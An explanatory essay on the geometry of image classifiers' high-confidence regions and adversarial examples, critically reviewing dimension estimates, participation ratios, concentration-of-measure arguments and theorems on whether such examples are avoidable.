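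## How much of pixel space does a network assign to each class?

A path between two images labelled "cat" shows that they lie in one region, but not how large that region is. Random images drawn from the cube would almost never land in a region that fills one part in 10^20 of it, so counting the share that the network confidently labels "cat" would miss such a region, even though it could pass close to every photograph. Two papers co-written by Stanislav Fort and Surya Ganguli therefore estimate a region's effective dimension, the number of directions along which it extends appreciably.

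### Searching random slices

Fort, Cubuk and colleagues (2022), in *What does a deep neural network confidently perceive?*, start from the rule that two randomly placed, unbounded flat shapes almost certainly cross if their dimensions add up to at least the dimension of the space. If the sum is smaller, they almost certainly miss each other. In three-dimensional space, for example, a random line will almost certainly cross a given plane but miss another random line. So if random 30-dimensional slices of a 3,072-dimensional space reliably hit an unknown flat shape, and 29-dimensional slices miss it, the shape must have 3,042 dimensions.

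They apply this to a network as follows:

1. Choose a target class, and a training photograph from a different class.
2. Choose d random perpendicular directions. Together they define a flat slice through the photograph.
3. Follow the gradient within the slice to the highest confidence it can reach in the target class. The search can adjust only d numbers, however many pixel values the image has.
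4. Repeat this ten times for each of many values of d, and fit a curve to the confidence reached.
5. Find the d at which the curve passes 50%, and subtract it from the dimension of pixel space.

For a ResNet that labelled over 90% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly, the estimated dimension was above 3,000 out of 3,072 for all ten classes, so slices of fewer than 72 dimensions were enough. Retraining the network from new random weights gave nearly the same values. The dimensions were also very high for a small convolutional network and a vision transformer.

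The subtraction needs a justification because a high-confidence region isn't an unbounded flat shape. Fort and colleagues justify it with Gordon's escape theorem, which bounds the chance that a random slice misses a set of any shape. The theorem replaces the set's dimension with a measure of how wide the set looks from the starting photograph.

For example, the region could be a ball of radius r in a D-dimensional space, with its centre at a distance L from the photograph. A random d-dimensional slice through the photograph typically comes within L × √(1 − d/D) of the centre. The slice hits the ball if this distance is no more than r, so the method gives the ball an effective dimension of about D × (r/L)².

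| Distance from the photograph to the ball's centre | Effective dimension, with D = 3,072 |
|---|---|
| 10 times the radius | 31 |
| 2 times the radius | 768 |
| 1.012 times the radius | 3,000 |

The ball has 3,072 dimensions in every row, so a result above 3,000 means that the region is very large compared with its distance from a typical photograph of something else. This is consistent with how easily small perturbations change labels.

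Some of the images found may not be valid, because the method as described has no step that keeps pixel values between 0 and 1. Hein and colleagues proved that ReLU networks become very confident far outside that range, so part of the measured region could lie there.

### Climbing out of static

Salvatore and colleagues measure the spread of images collected from a region by calculating their participation ratio. They collect up to a million images with the gradient search described earlier, which starts from static and stops at a confidence of 0.9.

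To do so, they find the perpendicular directions along which the images vary independently, and the variance along each, λ₁, λ₂ and so on. The participation ratio is

(λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

Suppose a set of points has variances of 4, 4 and 0 in three directions. The ratio is (4 + 4)²/(4² + 4²), or 2. If the third variance is 0.1 instead of 0, the ratio rises only to 2.05, although the points now vary in all three directions. Variances of 4, 1 and 0 give 25/17, or about 1.5, because the points vary less in the second direction than in the first. *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* (Chun, Canatar and colleagues, 2025) describes the measure as a soft count of directions and shows that it comes out too low when there are few samples.

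The second estimate divides each sample's distance to its second-nearest neighbour by its distance to its nearest. If the samples lie evenly on a surface of dimension d, the chance that this ratio exceeds μ is μ^(−d). The median ratio is then 2 on a line, 1.41 on a plane, 1.035 in 20 dimensions and 1.0014 in 500, so ratios closer to 1 indicate a higher dimension. The number of samples needed for a reliable estimate grows exponentially with d. With a million samples, the estimates for networks were still growing, roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the sample size, so Salvatore and colleagues report them as lower bounds.

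| Model | Pixel values | Participation ratio, network | Participation ratio, photographs | Neighbour estimate, network | Neighbour estimate, photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet, CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | about 3,060 | about 10 | at least 500 | about 20 |
| CLIP, "a photo of a cat", small images | 3,072 | 2,650 | 10 | at least 412 | 21 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 150,528 | over 130,000 | about 20 | – | – |
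| CLIP, rooms and other scenes, full-size images | 150,528 | over 135,000 | about 20 | at least 3,450 | about 45 |

Each row compares the network's region for a class or caption with real photographs of the same thing. The ImageNet experiment used nine classes and a lower confidence threshold, 0.8. The CLIP experiment used a threshold of 0.6 for the similarity between image and caption. A caption of random letters gave a region with dimensions statistically indistinguishable from those for meaningful captions, so the high dimensions don't come from the complexity of a concept such as a bedroom.

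Salvatore and colleagues call the gap between networks and photographs "exponential misalignment", because volume typically grows exponentially with dimension. With ten distinguishable positions along each direction, a 10-dimensional set would contain 10^10 images and a 3,060-dimensional set would contain 10^3,060. They argue that a 3,060-dimensional region comes close to every point in the cube, including every photograph, and that this closeness causes adversarial examples. Other researchers attribute adversarial examples to the dimension of pixel space itself, using theorems about the concentration of volume. In Salvatore and colleagues' account, the cause is instead the dimension of the region, which training can change.

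### Eighteen networks

If the argument is right, networks with smaller regions should be harder to fool. Salvatore and colleagues tested this on 18 CIFAR-10 networks whose robust accuracy, for perturbations of up to 8/255, ranged from 0% to a little over 70%. The more robust networks had lower participation ratios and lower neighbour estimates. For the most robust ones, the two measures averaged about 250 and 150, still far above the values for photographs. The participation ratio followed the same trend in ImageNet networks.

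The average hides large differences between classes. The table gives the classes for which the paper states a value.

| Robust accuracy of the network | Participation ratio by class |
|---|---|
| 43.2% | frog 3,016 (highest), dog 1,397 (lowest) |
| 60.0% | dog 307, horse 289 |
| 71.1% | horse 140, dog 133, deer 80 |

Only the five classes in the last two rows had samples that looked like the right animal. The samples from the 43.2% network were unrecognisable for every class. Its "frog" region scored almost as high as the regions of the network with no robust accuracy, so a network can become considerably more robust without much change in this measure for some classes.

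They also recorded how far each search moved from its starting static. The squared distance was about 600 for the regions with the lowest participation ratios and fell towards zero for those with the highest. Searches for "truck" that started from photographs of other classes moved slightly less far but gave much the same ranking of the networks. These distances are upper limits on the distance to the region, because following the gradient may not lead to its nearest point.

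### The distance to an ellipsoid

To explain why dimension and distance should go together, Salvatore and colleagues replace the region with a filled d-dimensional ellipsoid, a stretched ball, placed at random in a D-dimensional space. They estimate the average squared distance from a random point of the cube to this ellipsoid as

(D − d)/6 + max{ 0, √(d/6) − R }²

where R is the root mean square of the ellipsoid's radii. The first term covers the D − d directions in which the ellipsoid has no thickness. In each of them, the point and the ellipsoid's centre are two random numbers between 0 and 1, whose squared difference averages 1/6. The second term is the distance still left within the ellipsoid's own d directions, if the point lies beyond its surface. In their simulation, the radii range evenly from 6 to 30, so R is about 19.3.

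| d | First term | Second term | Squared distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 508.7 | 0 | 509 |
| 3,060 | 2.0 | 10.9 | 13 |
| 3,072 | 0 | 11.2 | 11 |

The paper gives about 500 for low dimensions, which agrees with the formula, but about 50 at full dimension, which is more than four times the formula's value. The formula seems to be wrong because its second term treats the ellipsoid as a ball of radius R. A point outside an ellipsoid tends to stick out along the narrow directions, where the surface is much closer to the centre. Solving for the nearest point on an ellipsoid with these radii gives a squared distance of about 52.

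A fall in squared distance from about 500 to about 50 still supports the general idea, but 50 is too far for adversarial examples of the usual kind. Changing every pixel value of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 moves it by a squared distance of 3.0, so the nearest point of the full-dimensional ellipsoid is about four times as far away in ordinary (unsquared) distance.

The fall depends on the radii as much as on the dimension. For a full-dimensional ball of radius 1, the formula gives (22.6 − 1)², or about 468, hardly less than for the 20-dimensional ellipsoid. Salvatore and colleagues chose the larger radii to match their estimate of the volume of a standard network's region, and that estimate assumes the region fills an ellipsoid. By the standard volume formula, their ellipsoid has more than 10^200 times the volume of the entire cube. The real region lies inside the cube, so its volume must be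 far smaller than the ellipsoid's.

### What the samples inherit from the static

The searches start from static, which varies equally in all 3,072 directions. If a search changes each image only slightly, the final images will also vary in all those directions, whatever the shape of the region they reach.

We can calculate the participation ratio of pure noise without using a network. For N samples in D dimensions, it is close to D × N/(D + N). With a million samples, this is about 3,063 for CIFAR-10-sized images and 130,800 for ImageNet-sized images. The values reported for standard networks are about 3,060 and over 130,000, respectively.

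Other measurements by Salvatore and colleagues confirm that the samples from standard networks are still essentially static. Their variances cluster around 0.1 in all directions, close to the variance of uniform static (1/12, or 0.083). The samples also contain equal amounts of coarse and fine detail, as static does, whereas photographs contain much more coarse detail. So for these networks, the participation ratio mainly describes the starting images.

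Different starting images could give a very different number for the same network. Plain-coloured images vary in only three directions, one for each colour channel. Kumano and colleagues found that some networks confidently label such images after few or no pixels have been changed, so a search starting from them might collect samples with a participation ratio not much above 3.

The short distances are more informative. Near almost any image of static, there is another image that a standard network labels "cat" with confidence above 0.9, and the same holds for the other nine classes. This shows how near the regions are, but a region can be near every point and still fill little of the space. If a net of thin threads spaced a centimetre apart hangs against a wall, every point on the wall is within half a centimetre of a thread, yet the threads cover very little of the wall.

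The participation ratio doesn't distinguish these cases. Three isolated points at the corners of an equilateral triangle have a ratio of 2, the same as the whole triangle, and a million isolated points scattered through the CIFAR-10 cube would have one of about 3,063. No image can have a confidence above 0.9 in two classes at once, so the ten CIFAR-10 regions can't overlap, and on average each fills at most a tenth of the cube. Yet each region's participation ratio is close to the maximum.

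Goodfellow and colleagues came closer to measuring volume when they counted the labels that a CIFAR-10 network gave to noise. About half of the network's confident errors were "frog" and none were "airplane", though most of the noise lay outside the cube of valid pixel values. Regions can evidently differ enormously in volume, and a ratio close to 3,072 for every class would not reveal the difference.

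### The dimension of what people recognise

In the strict mathematical sense, every such region has all 3,072 dimensions of pixel space. Confidence varies continuously with the pixel values, so each image in the region is surrounded by a small ball of images that also belong to it, and that ball extends in every direction. This holds however robust the network is. Only the set of images with a confidence of exactly 0.9 is thinner. Balasubramanian and colleagues prove that such a set normally has one dimension less than pixel space. The numbers 250 and 3,060 therefore measure how evenly a sample is spread.

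The same reasoning applies to people. Anyone who recognises a photograph of a cat will still recognise it after small, independent changes to every pixel value, so the set of images that people call "cat" also has the full dimension of pixel space. Salvatore and colleagues compare all the images that a network assigns to a class with only the photographs in a dataset, which leaves out most of the images that people would assign to that class.

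Chun and colleagues show that the neighbour estimate is much too high when the data contain noise, so faint noise on the photographs would raise it considerably. Noise changes the participation ratio less. The table gives the approximate participation ratio for CIFAR-10 cats, calculated from a ratio of 10 for clean photographs and a variance of 0.06 per pixel value, roughly that of CIFAR-10 photographs.

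| Images | Participation ratio |
|---|---|
| Clean photographs | 10 |
| Photographs with random noise of standard deviation 0.1 | 14 |
| Photographs with random noise of standard deviation 0.25 | 41 |
| Photographs shrunk to a quarter of the frame, with static around them | 250 |

A cat shrunk to 16 by 16 pixels would be hard to make out, but at ImageNet size the same arrangement would be easy to recognise and would score about 530. A standard network scores 130,000, so including such images would still leave a large gap between it and human vision. They do, however, weaken the claim that the most robust CIFAR-10 networks, which score about 250, remain exponentially far from human vision. A fair comparison would sample images for people and networks in the same way, for instance by altering static until a person sees a cat in it.

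Fort and colleagues also calculated the participation ratio of CIFAR-10 photographs. They reported 260 for a typical class, which is about the same as for the most robust networks and 26 times the 2026 paper's value of 10. If both papers use the same formula, 260 can't be right, because Fort and colleagues also report that about 98 directions contain 90% of the variance in a class. The ratio is largest when those directions share that variance equally, and even then it can't exceed 98/0.9², or 121. The value of 10 is compatible with this limit.

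### Does the size of the region cause adversarial examples?

A class can have a large region without making photographs vulnerable to adversarial examples. Tanay and Griffin's linear classifier, which uses only the overall brightness of an image's right half, has an enormous region for each class. Samples that began as static would keep almost all their variation, so their participation ratio would be close to the maximum of 10,000. These large regions make fooling images easy to find, but only a plainly visible change could make the classifier mislabel the images it was built for.

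The trend over 18 networks is a correlation, and it may partly result from how the samples were made. Adversarial training makes a network respond less to small changes. A search that starts from static then has to go further before the confidence reaches 0.9, and it replaces more of the static with patterns the network responds to. This would lower the participation ratio and lengthen the distance in any network that is hard to fool, even if the volume of its regions stayed the same. Salvatore and colleagues note that none of the networks had been trained to reduce the dimension, so their experiments don't show what reducing it directly would do.

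The fixed threshold also complicates the comparison. Robust networks are less confident in ordinary photographs, so a threshold of 0.9 excludes most cat photographs from a robust network's "cat" region but includes most of them in a standard network's. Lowering the threshold can only enlarge a region, so a comparison that set each network's threshold at its typical confidence on photographs might show a weaker trend.

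Robust networks can also have very large regions in other parts of pixel space. Balasubramanian and colleagues took a source image and two images that looked like other classes but received the source's label with high confidence. They measured the network's confidence in that label across the triangle with these three images as its corners. In adversarially trained networks, confidence remained high over a significant share of the triangle, well beyond the small perturbations used in training.

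Making a network resistant to perturbations can make the region it assigns to a class too large. In earlier work, an MNIST network was proven to classify 87% of digits correctly even when each pixel value changed by up to 0.4. Other researchers altered digits within that limit to make people see a different digit, while the network kept its original answer, as the proof required. The network agreed with people on only 60% of the altered digits.

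### Why the two papers seem to disagree

In 2022, Fort and colleagues found that better networks had regions of higher dimension. The dimension rose with the number of training images, from 250 to the full 50,000, and rose again when they added altered copies of the images. It also rose with the network's width (the number of units in each layer). During training, it fell at first and grew towards the end.

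Robustness also seemed to increase with the dimension of a network's regions. Among WideResNets of 11 widths, with 15 training runs for each, the networks with higher-dimensional regions lost less accuracy when the test images had random noise of standard deviation 0.05. They also made fewer errors on a benchmark of 15 common kinds of damage to images. This appears to contradict the 2026 finding that robust networks have regions of lower dimension.

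But the two papers measure different kinds of robustness. The 2022 paper tested random noise and ordinary damage, while the 2026 paper tested perturbations designed to fool the network. A network can withstand a good deal of noise and damage but almost no perturbation designed to fool it. The 2022 networks were all trained in the usual way, without adversarial examples. They also differed in width, which could explain both why some had larger regions and why those networks performed better on damaged images.

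The measures also differ. The slice method starts from photographs and uses a 50% confidence threshold, and its result depends on how large a region looks from those photographs. The participation ratio is calculated from static altered until the network is 90% confident. It can barely distinguish between standard networks, because static alone scores close to 3,063. Neither paper applies both methods to the same networks, so it remains open whether the slice method would also give adversarially trained networks a lower dimension. The calculation for a ball suggests that it would, if confident images of other classes lie further from each photograph in those networks.

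Differences in overall confidence might explain much of both trends. Doubling all of a network's scores leaves every label unchanged but enlarges every region above a fixed confidence threshold. More training tends to make networks more confident, and adversarial training makes them less so. Averaging several networks also lowers confidence wherever they disagree. This fits Fort and colleagues' finding that combining networks, unlike every other way of improving them that they tested, raised accuracy but reduced the dimension. Their own explanation is that a group is confident only where its members' regions overlap, so the missing dimensions add up. If each of three networks has regions 30 dimensions short of the full space, the group's regions are about 90 short. The measurements followed this rule well for small groups.

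Networks trained on randomly shuffled labels fit the 2022 trend. They can't label new images correctly, and Fort and colleagues found that their regions had a lower dimension than those of networks trained on the real labels. But in Fort's later experiments with multi-attacks, a network trained on random labels was easier to attack than one trained on the real labels. This is harder to reconcile with the idea that large regions make a network easy to fool, which implies that networks trained on random labels should be harder to fool.

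## Does high dimension make fooling inputs unavoidable?

Some researchers attribute adversarial examples to the high dimension of pixel space. If they are right, then for any classifier of large images, however well trained, most photographs are close to an image it misclassifies. Their argument relies on a geometric fact called concentration of measure.

### Almost everything is near the equator

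On a sphere of radius 1 in n dimensions, the squares of a point's n coordinates add up to 1, so each square averages 1/n, and a typical coordinate of a random point is about 1/√n in size. In the 3,072 dimensions of CIFAR-10, that is 0.018. If we treat any one coordinate as the height above an equator, 99.4% of the surface is at a height between −0.05 and 0.05, compared with only 5% on an ordinary globe of radius 1.

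The northern hemisphere of a sphere holds half of its surface. If the radius is 1, adding every point within 0.05 of the hemisphere raises the share to 52.5% on an ordinary globe and to 99.7% in 3,072 dimensions. That distance is very short compared with the roughly 1.41 between two random points on the 3,072-dimensional sphere.

The same is true of sets with other shapes. By the isoperimetric inequality, no set gains less area when it expands by a given distance than a cap (all the points within some distance of a pole) of the same area. So at least 99.7% of the sphere lies within 0.05 of any set that covers half of it, even one made of scattered fragments.

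Much smaller sets are also close to most points. A cap with 1% of the area starts at a height of about 2.33/√n, because 1% of a normal distribution lies more than 2.33 standard deviations above the average. A typical point is near the equator, so it is about that far from the cap.

| Dimensions | Distance from a typical point to a cap with 1% of the area |
|---|---|
| 3 | 1.37 |
| 500 | 0.10 |
| 3,072 | 0.042 |
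| 150,528 | 0.006 |

### From rare errors to nearby errors

If the 1% is the set of points that a classifier gets wrong, then a typical point in 3,072 dimensions is at most about 0.042 from an error, wherever the errors are. *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018) proves this for any classifier of points on a sphere. The limit rises only slowly as errors become rarer. In 500 dimensions, reducing the error rate from 1% to one in 10 million raises it from 0.10 to 0.23.

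"Adversarial Spheres" tested the idea on an artificial task, telling points on a 500-dimensional sphere of radius 1 from points on a surrounding sphere of radius 1.3. A ReLU network trained on 50 million points made no errors on 20 million new ones. A gradient search that stayed on the spheres still found errors. These were on average 0.18 from a random point on the inner sphere, whereas the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

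The theorem applies only to classifiers that make some errors, so it does not show that errors are unavoidable. Gilmer and colleagues also trained a simpler network whose decision boundary is always an ellipsoid. With unlimited training data, it separated the spheres perfectly and had no adversarial examples. When it was trained on a million points instead, most of the ellipsoid's 500 axes had the wrong length. These length errors cancelled out on random points, so the network still classified all 20 million test points correctly, but it misclassified some points along those axes.

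### Bounds for every classifier

Even a classifier that makes no errors on ordinary images can have adversarial examples, because a small change can move an image into another class's region. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, prove that this must happen under certain conditions. Their main theorem concerns the cube of valid images. Choose a class whose decision region fills at most half of the cube, and let U be the highest density of that class's images relative to an even spread over the cube. A random image of the class is then either misclassified already or within a Euclidean distance ε of another label with probability at least

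1 − U × e^(−πε²) / (2πε)

(The paper prints 2π instead of π in the exponent, a slip that Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, corrected.)

With U = 1 and ε = 1, the probability is 99.3%. But U = 1 means the images are spread evenly over the cube, so they are pure static. For ε = 1.74, the length of a perturbation that shifts every CIFAR-10 value by 8/255, the guarantee disappears once U exceeds about 150,000. A class reaches that density if it fills a box covering 99.6% of the range of each pixel value. Such a box is a slightly smaller cube, so adversarial examples would still exist in it, but this formula would no longer prove it.

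The theorem is also weak for the max norm. Suppose a classifier splits the cube according to whether one particular pixel value is above 0.5. Changing every value by up to 8/255 can alter its answer for only about 6% of images spread evenly over the cube. A Euclidean perturbation of the same total length can put all its change into that one value.

Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, instead assume that a smooth generator produces natural images from d normally distributed random numbers. A change of length r in those numbers moves the image by at most L × r. If no class makes up more than half of the images, at least 83% of them are within 2L of an image with a different label. If we scale the images so that their average norm matches that of the random numbers, which is about √d, then with L = 1 and d = 10,000 a perturbation of length 2L is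 about 2% of the norm of a typical image.

This bound depends on the generator, not on the number of pixels. It also covers changes that stay among the images the generator can produce, and it applies to any way of labelling them, including a person's. Fawzi and colleagues point out that if people resist small perturbations, then no smooth generator with many independent inputs can describe natural images.

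### Errors under random noise

In *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) apply the same geometry to real photographs with random noise added. They don't need to know how natural images are distributed, because they choose the distribution of the noise.

Suppose a network mislabels 1% of the noisy copies of a CIFAR-10 photograph, which has 3,072 values, when the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 for each value. The noisy copies are typically 0.1 × √3,072, or 5.54, from the photograph. If the boundary of the mislabelled region is flat, it is 2.33 × 0.1, or about 0.23, from the photograph, so the nearest error is more than 20 times closer than a typical noisy copy.

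Neural networks don't have flat boundaries, so the researchers compared the predicted distance with the distance to the nearest error that a gradient search could find. The two were close for most test photographs in CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The largest difference was for an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, whose errors were further away than predicted.

The isoperimetric inequality implies that at least half of the noisy copies are within 0.23 of an error, whatever the shape of the error region. The original photograph could still be further from an error. An adversarially trained MNIST network resisted small perturbations better than an ordinary network but did no better on noise, so one kind of robustness can improve without the other.

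This makes nearby errors less surprising, but it doesn't explain why networks misclassify noisy images that people can still recognize. Training on noisy images doesn't solve the problem. A CIFAR-10 network trained with noise of standard deviation 0.15 was 99.9% accurate on noisy training images but only 77.5% on noisy test images.

### Photographs are not spread evenly

Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, take human vision as evidence that a robust classifier of natural images can exist, and ask what the images must be like for this to be possible. In high dimensions, nearly all of a region's volume lies close to its border. If we remove every point within ε of the border, only a tiny core remains, and only images in the core are safe from perturbations of size ε. A robust classifier can therefore exist only if most images of at least one class lie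 in an exponentially small volume. Conversely, they prove that if every class lies in such a small set and the sets are far enough apart, a classifier can be robust by giving each set's label to everything within ε of it.

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues found that photographs easily meet the first condition. For each class, they calculated the volume of a box around its images, with sides along the directions in which the images vary. For photographs of vegetable seeds at 96 by 96 pixels, the average class's box fills about 10^−34,900 of the cube. This figure is rough because they had to expand 300 photographs per class to at least 30,000 by flipping, cropping and filtering. But for boxes anywhere near this small, the formula of Shafahi and colleagues gives a probability below zero, so it guarantees nothing. Nobody has shown that the classes are also far enough apart to meet the second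 condition.

In another comparison, dimension matters less than the kind of image. Shafahi and colleagues enlarged MNIST digits by replacing each pixel with a block of identical pixels. They prove that doubling the width and height doubles the Euclidean distance needed to fool the best possible classifier. The norms of the images also double, so the perturbation needed stays the same size relative to the image. Networks with ordinary training nevertheless became easier to fool on larger digits, while adversarially trained ones followed the theorem. At 56 by 56 pixels, the digits have 3,136 values, slightly more than a CIFAR-10 photograph, but CIFAR-10 networks were far easier to fool. Shafahi and colleagues think the greater variety of the photographs explains at least part of this difference.

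Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues varied the resolution of the same images from 64 by 64 to 400 by 400 pixels. They measured the average squared change per pixel value needed to fool the most robust network at each size on 90% of images. As resolution rose, this fell about sixfold for photographs of food and more than twentyfold for a task in which networks identify which AI system generated a picture. Higher resolution therefore does make networks easier to fool in practice, though the theorems don't explain why. Part of the fall is due to the measure, because small changes per pixel add up over more pixels. For the food photographs, the total Euclidean length of the perturbation rose from about 2.0 to 5.2.

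Training made a large difference at every resolution. At 400 by 400 pixels, fooling a ResNet-50 on food photographs took nearly six times as much change per pixel after adversarial training. Ordinary networks are therefore much less robust than geometry allows. Gilmer and colleagues reached a similar conclusion for MNIST. They constructed a hypothetical set of errors that contains 1% of digits and is 6.59 from an average digit. For a real network with an error rate of 0.7%, the average distance to an error was only 1.3.

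### On and off the manifold

If natural images vary along only a few directions, an attacker has many other directions to use. In *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples* (2018), Khoury and Hadfield-Menell call the number of these other directions the codimension, which is the dimension of pixel space minus that of the data manifold. If a class of CIFAR-10 photographs has about 20 dimensions, its codimension is about 3,052.

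To resist perturbations of size ε, a classifier must be correct throughout a tube of radius ε around the manifold. The tube extends in all 3,072 directions, but the training photographs lie on the manifold and provide little information about the rest of the tube. A classifier can therefore label the whole manifold correctly and still be wrong just beside it. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell consider high codimension a key reason adversarial examples are so common, although they found that some learning algorithms are less sensitive to it than others.

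Errors also occur on the manifold. In *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018), Stutz and colleagues used an approximation of the manifold to search only among natural-looking images. They found adversarial examples there, as did the searches with image generators described earlier. Ordinary adversarial examples left the manifold. Stutz and colleagues regard errors on the manifold as essentially the same as errors on new test images, so better generalisation should reduce them. *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (2021) notes that both studies used only synthetic data and small datasets.

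Errors off the manifold are avoidable in principle. Fawzi and colleagues show that, given a perfect generator, any classifier can be repaired by replacing each input with the nearest image the generator can produce and classifying that image. The smallest perturbation that fools the repaired classifier is at least half as long as the smallest one that fools the original while staying within the generator's images. In practice, it is difficult to obtain such a generator and to find the nearest image.

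### The Iowa result

Gao, Lu and colleagues at the University of Iowa (2024) attribute fooling inputs to the network rather than to the high dimension of the input space. In *Feature compression is the root cause of adversarial fragility*, presented at ICLR in 2026, they compare networks with the best possible classifier for the same data.

Their simplest theorem concerns d random points in d dimensions, each with its own label and with coordinates drawn from a standard normal distribution. The points are about √(2d) apart, so a classifier that assigns the label of the nearest point tolerates any perturbation up to half that distance, or about 39 when d = 3,072.

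If a linear network gives each point a score of exactly 1 for its own class and 0 for all the others, the weights for a class must be perpendicular to the other d − 1 points, which leaves only one possible direction. A point typically extends only about 1 unit in its class's direction, although its total length is about 55. Nothing else about the point affects its score for that class. Gao and colleagues call this feature compression. An attacker can switch the point's label with a perturbation of length about 2, whatever the value of d. The ratio of this network's robustness to the best possible robustness therefore shrinks in proportion to 1/√d.

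The theorem depends on random data, a linear network and exact scores. Further theorems allow more layers and 2^d data points, but still assume linear networks. For nonlinear networks, the researchers analyse small changes around a point and obtain the same gap, but much of this result follows from their assumption that the network's gradients are random and unrelated to the direction between the classes.

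The tests on photographs were small. For four pairs of dog photographs from ImageNet, fooling a network took a perturbation 6% to 8% as large as half the pixel distance between the two photographs. The factor 1/√d alone would give about 0.3% at the usual ImageNet size. Half the distance between two photographs is also a poor estimate of what an ideal classifier could tolerate, since the image halfway between them shows both photographs superimposed.

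The University of Iowa (2026) announced that deep networks are "fundamentally limited" on high-dimensional data, but the theorems establish this only for the networks and data they describe. The paper lists more general data, architectures and training methods as future work. The theorems also show that a robust classifier exists for the same data, which is evidence against the idea that high dimension alone makes adversarial examples unavoidable.

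### Static and confidence

Concentration of measure helps explain how a network can label nearly all new photographs correctly even though most of them lie close to images it gets wrong. It explains much less about fooling images, because the theorems concern where labels change, not how confident the network is.

Static is spread evenly over the cube, so it meets the assumptions of Shafahi and colleagues. If a class's decision region fills 0.1% of the CIFAR-10 cube, their inequality implies that 99.9% of static images lie within a distance of 2.5 from it, while two random static images are about 22.6 apart. But a network could give every class a confidence of about 0.1 on all of these images. Small changes would then often switch the top label without producing a fooling image.

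The same inequality applies to a high-confidence region only if it fills a fixed share of the cube, and high dimension doesn't force a network to have such a region. Suppose a CIFAR-10 network were confident only within a distance of 3 from one of its 50,000 training photographs. Its high-confidence regions would together fill less than one part in 10^1,990 of the cube, and static would practically never fall in or near them.

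Shafahi and colleagues note that their guarantee also does not apply to a classifier that can answer "don't know", because the labelled part of the cube can then be very small. An attacker might still use faint perturbations to push photographs into the "don't know" region, so such a classifier could reject every meaningless image and still fail on slightly altered photographs.
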